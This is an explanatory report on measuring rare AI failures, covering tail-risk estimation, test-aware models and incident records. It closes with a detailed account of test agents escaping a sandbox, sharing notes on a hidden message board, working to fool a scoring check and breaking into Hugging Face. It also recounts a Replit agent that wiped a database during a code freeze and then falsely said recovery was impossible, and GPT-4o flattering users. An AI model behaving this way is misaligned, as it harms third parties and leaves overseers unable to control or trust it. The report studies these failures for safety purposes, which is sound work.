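Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same method on real chatbot users' prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among the next 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

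One likely cause of a poor forecast is a type of query too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.32% of the prompts belonged to a type that was unusually effective at extracting it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, its ten highest scores all came from ordinary prompts, and a line through those scores could fit perfectly and still badly underestimate the worst case. A better formula wouldn't help if scores on common prompts provide little information about scores on rare ones.

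Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their queries were probably more alike than those of real users. For each substance, a single AI model wrote all 100,000 queries from the same instruction.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model further so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, which makes its worst behaviour easier to forecast. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A version meant to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. All the models they trained had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

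The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to improve its score may learn to do so without becoming safer. Their score for the password game covered only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply. When they checked longer replies from one model before the extra training, it leaked the password in 388 out of 8,064. In 170 of those 388 (44%), the leak came only after the first token, so the score would have missed it. The trained model leaked in none, so the training had not simply moved the leaks to a later part of the reply.

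### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A test that collects only one answer to each question can also miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five small open models trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer to each request by taking the model's most likely word at every step, then generated 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

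| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests rose from 5 to about 230. The extra answers also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues took few answers per request, but less safe when they took about 1,000.

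A request counts in the right-hand column if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so these percentages don't show how often a model misbehaves. A user who asks once will almost never see the rare harmful answer, but someone determined to get it can keep asking, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will produce it by accident.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, but importance sampling gets a similar estimate from far fewer. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model, alter it to give harmful answers much more often, and sample answers from it. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. The estimate is the average of these weights over all the sampled answers, with harmless answers counted as zero.

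Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the copy does so 1 time in 5. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones, while 500 from the copy would contain about 100. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each harmful answer, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate.

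In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is imprecise for the rarest failures, because even 10,000 ordinary samples give only a rough estimate of how often they happen. If 10 of the 10,000 are harmful, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The copy also has to be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could give. If the original has a rare way of failing that the copy almost never shows, the estimate will usually be too low. Testers need the model's weights to make the copy, so outside evaluators can't use this method on a commercial model unless the developer lets them. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during a test. This is a greater concern for an agent that can reach other computers than for a model that only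 produces text nobody acts on.

### Estimating a failure nobody has found

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a model's internal structure to calculate the chance of a catastrophic output, without first finding an input that causes one. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of this is (1/100)²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody could find such an input by sampling, but researchers could measure how often each feature is strongly active and multiply the 20 probabilities.

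That multiplication has the same weakness as the one for the four barriers around a sandbox. If a single condition switches on all 20 features, the true chance could be close to 1 in 100.

In the simplest version of the proposal, the analyst describes the model's inputs as a probability distribution and works out how the first layer changes it. The analyst then passes an approximation of the result to the next layer, and repeats this until the output. But the approximation can leave out how the layers are related. For example, a network's first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and its second layer might calculate the same answer again and output 1 if the two agree. They always agree, so the probability of a 1 is 100%. An analyst whose approximation leaves out the connection between the two answers will treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate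 50%.

The Alignment Research Center considers this layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to explain the idea. It also reports that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Calculating exact answers would generally take far too long, so the group aims for an estimate good enough to tell a harmless model from one that would sometimes cause harm deliberately.

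Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also used a model's internal activity, but on a much simpler problem. They estimated how often tiny models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular token, for tokens chosen between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion times. Earlier methods that searched for inputs triggering the rarest tokens often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead broke a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a chance of 1 in a million might become six stages, each passed by 1 in 10 of the cases that reach it.

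When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method performed best on two of the three models and nearly tied for best on the other. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might sensibly choose the older method, even though it would raise more false alarms.

### Does the test resemble real use?

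The rule of three and the straight-line forecast both assume that the test queries are a fair sample of what users will send. Small differences between the two can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each. The rewording wasn't meant to defeat the safety training, but it often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from less than 1 in a million to 19%.

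A large set of queries is more reliable than any single query. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst of the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so most of the remaining requests were rewordings of ones in the first group. Real users will also ask about things the test doesn't cover.

A developer with a product already in use can take its test queries from real conversations. OpenAI does this in a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI uses the rate of bad replies as its forecast, which it can check after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations.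 For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data from the model's real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its simulation with two simpler forecasts, one based on the previous model's rates and the other on deliberately difficult prompts. For types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 12 of 15 comparisons. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they are more convincing because it committed to its predictions in advance.

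The method is better suited to common misbehaviour than to tail risks. Even if OpenAI had tested one model on all 1.3 million conversations and found no examples of some failure, its true rate could still have been about 1 in 430,000. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability that earlier models lacked.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider using public collections of chats instead, since prompts that researchers write themselves can be narrow or easy to recognise as tests. But public chats are unlikely to match the mix of requests that any one company receives.

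### Judges and long runs

A person, or more often another AI model, judges whether each answer counts as a failure. Small errors by this judge matter more as failures become rarer. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a request that gets only harmless answers still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. False alarms could explain some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, but probably not most of them, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B.

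A judge can also miss failures. If it misses half of them at random, the estimate will be half the true rate, which is a small error for this field. It is worse if the judge consistently misses certain kinds of failure. The Alignment Research Center considers a judge that is weaker than the model it checks. If the model can identify harmful actions that the judge can never detect, it could take only those, and the measured failure rate would be zero.

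Most of these methods have been tried only on short answers. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Jones and colleagues tested for some behaviours that would matter in an agent, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, but they used two-option multiple-choice questions. They caution that a model's answers might not match what it does when it can act freely.

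An agent has many more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a run of 200 steps has about a 2% chance of at least one. The real figure could be higher or lower, because one bad step can lead to others and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

Importance sampling also becomes harder over a long run, because the weights for each step multiply. If the altered copy is twice as likely as the original to take each of 20 steps, the run's weight is about one-millionth. If it is half as likely, the weight is about a million. A few runs with huge weights can then determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they have not tested it. The formula also requires a simulated user.

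### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when people are testing it might behave differently in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

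Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, using questions chosen to bring out each model's best performance. They treat the results as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. Some models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later.

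A model that recognises a test may not act on it. The best evidence that some models do comes from experiments, also summarised by Li and colleagues, in which changing the internal activity linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found weaker recognition in open models, with 24 out of 37 doing better than chance and the best scoring 0.714. Describing a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, but this is less direct evidence because a hypothetical question isn't necessarily a test.

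Test awareness can make a model behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it expects no real consequences in a simulation. The kind of test it suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links suspicion of an ability test, but not of a safety test, to greater compliance with requests. A developer could therefore reduce the overall rate of test awareness without changing the kind that affects safety.

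Test awareness also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Out of 3,000 clean tests, only the 300 it failed to recognise are evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of misbehaviour instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, more testing gives no information about real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

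There are two partial remedies for models recognizing tests. Alignment Research Center points out that even a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so a good estimate of very small probabilities might expose it. OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid much of the problem, since models showed signs of test awareness in them about as rarely as in real use. Replaying a chat requires only text, but to test an agent realistically, developers also have to imitate the files, websites and computers it would work with, and any flaw in the imitation is a clue that the agent is being tested.

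## What do incident records show about AI systems in use?

Incident records show that released AI systems fail in many ways, usually with minor consequences and occasionally with serious ones. These failures happened in real use, which tests can only imitate. The records don't show what share of uses end in failure, because the people who keep them rarely know how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported.

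### What the main records count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that relies mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Because the harm need only be alleged, an event can enter the database before anyone has established what happened. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

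Few of the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026 concern agents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 11 on agents, hacking and similar misuse combined, compared with 27 on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence campaigns. The selection also depends on what its editor chose to look for. After noticing fake election videos from Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern that small country. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least one entry also describes an older event, a wrongful arrest from 2021.

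The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news stories automatically. An AI model writes the summaries and the reasons for each label. The monitor covers incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined.

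Many of the hazards are only warnings. Of 17 entries from the first two days of that month, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings about AI, including Elon Musk's statement that it might cause human extinction. Another entry, dated December 2, concerned Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, reached in 2025. The monitor is a good guide to what newspapers print about AI, but its counts can rise without any AI system having done anything new.

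The Loss of Control Observatory has a narrower subject, scheming, in which an AI system pursues a goal its user didn't intend and hides the fact or works around the rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with government support and finds cases in posts on the social network X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that it had logged more than 1,600 cases in 2026 by late August. In one, a gym member's personal AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular class so its user could have the place.

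Most of the people who posted were software developers using AI at work, so the Observatory is much more likely to hear about a coding agent than about one in a hospital. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June. Some of the increase may come from people paying more attention, since July was also when news came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

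Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) took more care over each case in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Each record needed a source they could open and a quotation that established the event. One curator settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked them all. This check could catch mistakes but couldn't show whether two people labelling separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

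| Record | What it counts | Where reports come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | News and public submissions | 362 for 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Harm, and events that could lead to it | News, collected automatically | About 19,565 by December 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Signs of scheming | Posts on X | Over 1,600 in 2026 by late August |
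| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | 17 kinds of source | 487 by September 2026 |

Nobody can add these totals together, because the records overlap and count different things. The Agent Incident Registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. Kumar and colleagues found no customer who had lost anything, so they recorded it as a demonstration. Demonstrations and privately reported flaws make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those 285 involved real harm.

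### Two failures that users found

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Users soon began posting conversations in which the updated model praised plainly bad ideas. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

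That May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was an extra reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened an existing one that had been limiting flattery.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so these impressions were its only evidence against releasing the update, and it released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

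The flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, but nobody was scoring replies for it, so even a much larger test with the same scoring would have missed it. The user trial was also a weaker check than it looked. Training had pushed the model to win users' approval, and OpenAI then used users' approval to check the result. This was a common-cause failure, because the preference for agreeable answers distorted both the training and the check.

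Nobody knows how much harm the update did. A flattering reply to someone in a mental health crisis may leave no trace outside the conversation. A database would probably list the whole episode as a single incident, however many people received such replies.

The other failure affected one user. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which builds and runs software from instructions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent then ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

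When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had deleted the data and that recovery was impossible. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' live databases from their development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

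The code freeze was a weak safeguard because it was only a written instruction to an agent that still had the access it needed to delete everything. Separate databases are a real safeguard because they protect data whether or not the agent follows instructions. The backup was the only safeguard that worked, and Lemkin nearly didn't use it because the agent had told him it would fail.

Other companies' agents have since caused similar data losses. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one that deleted a company's live database and its backups, and another that deleted a live database while working in a test environment. A third reportedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

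The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database in ordinary use.

### How a failure reaches a database

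Before a failure can appear in a public record, someone has to notice it (detection), connect it to an AI system (attribution), write it down (recording) and tell outsiders (disclosure). Whoever keeps the public record then has to find the account (capture). A reported near miss from 2026 shows how much can depend on each step.

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information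 with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were reportedly in the air.

Officials caught the mistake just in time, when they took a closer look at the intelligence. They traced it to a chatbot, although the standard format may have hindered this by making a machine's guess look like an analyst's finding. It is not known whether anyone formally recorded the incident. Industries with a long history of dangerous accidents routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

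The incident took months to become public, and its disclosure depended on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. After CNN published the story, anyone compiling incidents from the news could record it, but the Loss of Control Observatory would have little reason to include it because it tracks scheming and this incident involved a wrong answer.

The evidence for the story is reasonable but thin. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is that person's guess at what would have followed a boarding. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If the account is right, an ordinary chatbot error nearly caused an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers, and the public learned of it only because a few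 people decided to talk.

Incident counts depend on how many failures people notice and report, as well as how many occur. Suppose 1,000 failures occur. People notice half of them, trace 40% of those to an AI system, and write down half of the traced cases. Companies disclose 20% of the written cases, and half of those enter a database, which leaves 10 entries. If companies then disclose 40% of their written cases, the database will have 20 entries, even though AI systems fail no more often.

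Companies that monitor their own AI systems still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026, during an automated test, an Anthropic model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia website. According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

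Incidents that companies must report by law don't necessarily appear in a public database. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report a "serious incident", defined to include only harm that has already occurred, within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that these reports go to different authorities and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. California's law doesn't require individual incident reports to be published either.

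Safeguards' successes are even harder to find in incident records than their failures. For 390 of the 487 entries in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed, and companies seldom announce that one has worked. Incident records therefore can't supply the rate at which each safeguard works, which an event tree requires.

### When people blame AI without evidence

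People can also wrongly blame AI for failures. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, might be responsible.

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives more ordinary explanations for the failures. The aviation agency's trouble was linked to a router installation, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI. Mullin himself said he was 98% sure the failures were not cyberattacks and described them as unrelated to each other.

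Real events made the rumour more believable. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. After that, people could suspect AI agents whenever a large computer system failed. An automated monitor that counts plausible hazards could easily include such a rumour, so a count based on news may be too high in some places even while it misses most real failures.

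### Why a count is not a rate

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an analyst needs a denominator, the number of uses or hours of operation during which the incidents occurred. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simple form,

incidents recorded = uses × harmful incidents per use × chance that an incident is recorded

The 55% rise in a year in incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database could reflect changes in AI use, safety, or reporting. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the chance of recording an incident stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 20% and the chance of recording was again unchanged, incidents per use rose by about 29%. If neither use nor safety changed, the rise came from editors and journalists finding a larger share of the incidents that occurred.

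According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But this ratio also depends on how much other AI news is published, so a surge in articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making anyone safer.

Entries also differ enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database to estimate the number of conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users seeking support. The model found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals, so nearly all of that total must come from a few entries that summarised a wider problem, including one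 based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries grew sixfold and the estimated number of cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure shows how fast the harm itself grew.

Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing trends instead of totals. If a database catches 1% of cases in each of two years, the ratio between the counts will be right even though both are far too low. An analyst would estimate how fast harm and use are growing and judge whether harm per use is rising or falling. When the experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. The method depends on reporting habits staying fairly steady, which is doubtful in a year when break-ins by AI agents were front-page news.

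Without a denominator, the registry's data on generative AI systems that acted on their own can't establish that more independent systems are more dangerous, though they may well be. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But most of the records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw and reported it before anyone got hurt. Among records of attacks and spontaneous failures in real use, harm was about as common for assistants (6 of 7 cases) as for fully autonomous systems (30 of 33).

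### How bad the reported failures were

A project called Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected public complaints about misbehaving agents. Its published figures cover 3,607 reports from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Nobody has verified them, and a language model assigned the labels. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gives this breakdown by severity:

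| Severity | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Missing or unreadable rating | 27 | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five reports describe harm that was trivial or reversible. The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, where an agent does more than its user asked, and 622 reports (17.2%) involved destructive actions. For someone giving a coding agent access to their files, a good backup would fix most of the kinds of trouble people describe, but about 1 report in 30 describes something worse.

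The 3.4% is the share of complaints that involve severe harm. It doesn't measure the chance that an agent causes such harm, because people complain about a small and unusual selection of what agents do. Programmers may not report trivial annoyances, which would make the severe share too high, while a company that has lost its customers' data may keep quiet on legal advice, which would make the share too low.

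The breakdown is even less informative about the largest losses, because the severe category has no upper limit. It covers irreversible harms, which range from a lost folder of photographs to a death. Suppose, for illustration, that an average minor case cost $100, a significant one $5,000 and a severe one $100,000. The 3,607 reports would add up to about $15 million, with nearly 80% of it from the 121 severe cases. One more case at California's threshold of $1 billion would cost about 65 times as much as all the others together, yet it would raise the share of reports rated severe by less than 0.03 of a percentage point.

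The sharp fall from 38.1% to 17.1% to 3.4% doesn't show how quickly harms become rarer as they grow more severe. An exceedance curve requires losses measured in dollars or injuries, but these categories are verbal descriptions that each cover an unknown range of losses. Even if none of the reports described a catastrophe, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes at about 1 in 1,200 reports, and these reports are not a random sample.

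### The uses nobody reports

Some critics think incident records make AI look far more dangerous than it is. AI Central compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, which are rare and dramatic enough to fill the news. Successful uses go unreported, so readers have nothing to compare the failures with. The newsletter argues that many incidents also prove less serious when examined. The false tip about a killing ended up in a spam filter, and Philadelphia police say a person reviews every tip before it can reach an investigator.

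The critics are right that complaints alone can't establish a rate of harm, because they don't reveal how many agent sessions took place. The 622 destructive actions would amount to one for about every 16,000 sessions if there were 10 million sessions, or one for about every 16 million if there were 10 billion. But the records also leave out unreported harm. The Loss of Control Observatory thinks its figures are too low, because a case counts only if someone notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it. Since nobody knows the number of sessions or the amount of unreported harm, the records can't show whether agents are safe or dangerous.

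The argument that incidents look less serious on inspection is weaker, because it rests on how much damage each event did, which is a poor guide to tail risk. The false tip caused no harm because safeguards set up by other people stopped it, and Anthropic didn't find out about it for about two months. The same behavior towards a less careful recipient would have done more damage.

Incident-free use of an AI system is also mainly evidence about similar uses. A billion harmless conversations about recipes and homework reveal little about what happens when an analyst gives a chatbot secret intercepts during a war. To calculate the rate of incidents like the one involving the Chinese ship, we would need to know how many intelligence reports analysts have prepared with a chatbot's help, and that number isn't public.

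## How did AI agents under test break into real organisations in 2026?

AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026 while developers were testing how well the agents could hack. The developers had switched off many of the safeguards that protect their products, and the agents had ways out of the sandboxes meant to contain them. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

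Most of the detail comes from two reports published on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from advanced AI. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, relies mainly on the company's own statements.

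### The test and the sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data from the target. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions or "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

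An internal OpenAI research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, played a smaller part. The research model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

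Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Many of them used the same password for it. Flaws in the service let agents reach the internet, and it didn't hide one agent's activity from another.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent needed files from the internet that it couldn't reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On May 12 another agent left a note in the service asking for a file it needed, and the next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using internet access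 it wasn't allowed to have.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. An alarm went off the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service late on July 4. OpenAI found out that the agents had administrator control only after the outage.

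OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared password from new work and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to its report, its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

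### The attack

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. That evening, one of them started a new message board in the package service, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those launched, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Much of the agents' discussion was about cheating. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the data that would count as proof of success on any of their tasks. They didn't simply submit it because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this check. Some took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents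 could have cheated successfully without this work.

The agents went to Hugging Face to look for records from other runs of the test. On July 10 one of them found working passwords on the public internet for the site and posted them on the message board. Early the next day it got a Hugging Face server to release private data. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. Wijk and colleagues put the total at about 700. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

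Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Early accounts had instead described the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks.

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of connected machines. They took credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the site's public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

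The reported incidents fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophe. But the harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. Someone who wanted to damage Hugging Face, or the many developers who download models from it, could have done much more harm with the same access.

### What started it and what made it worse

The break-ins began with OpenAI giving impossible tasks to agents whose training had rewarded workarounds. In one training task, an agent was supposed to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the scoring system rewarded it. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the computers around the agent had both become more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

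If the isolation had worked, this would have led only to failed tests and perhaps a few strange transcripts. Instead, flaws in the package service let one agent escape, and the message board let all the others follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. One or two will probably get out if the agents are separate, but if they can share what they find, one success can let out all 1,200.

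This was a common-cause failure because many of the barriers depended on the package service. OpenAI now says each security goal needs several independent controls.

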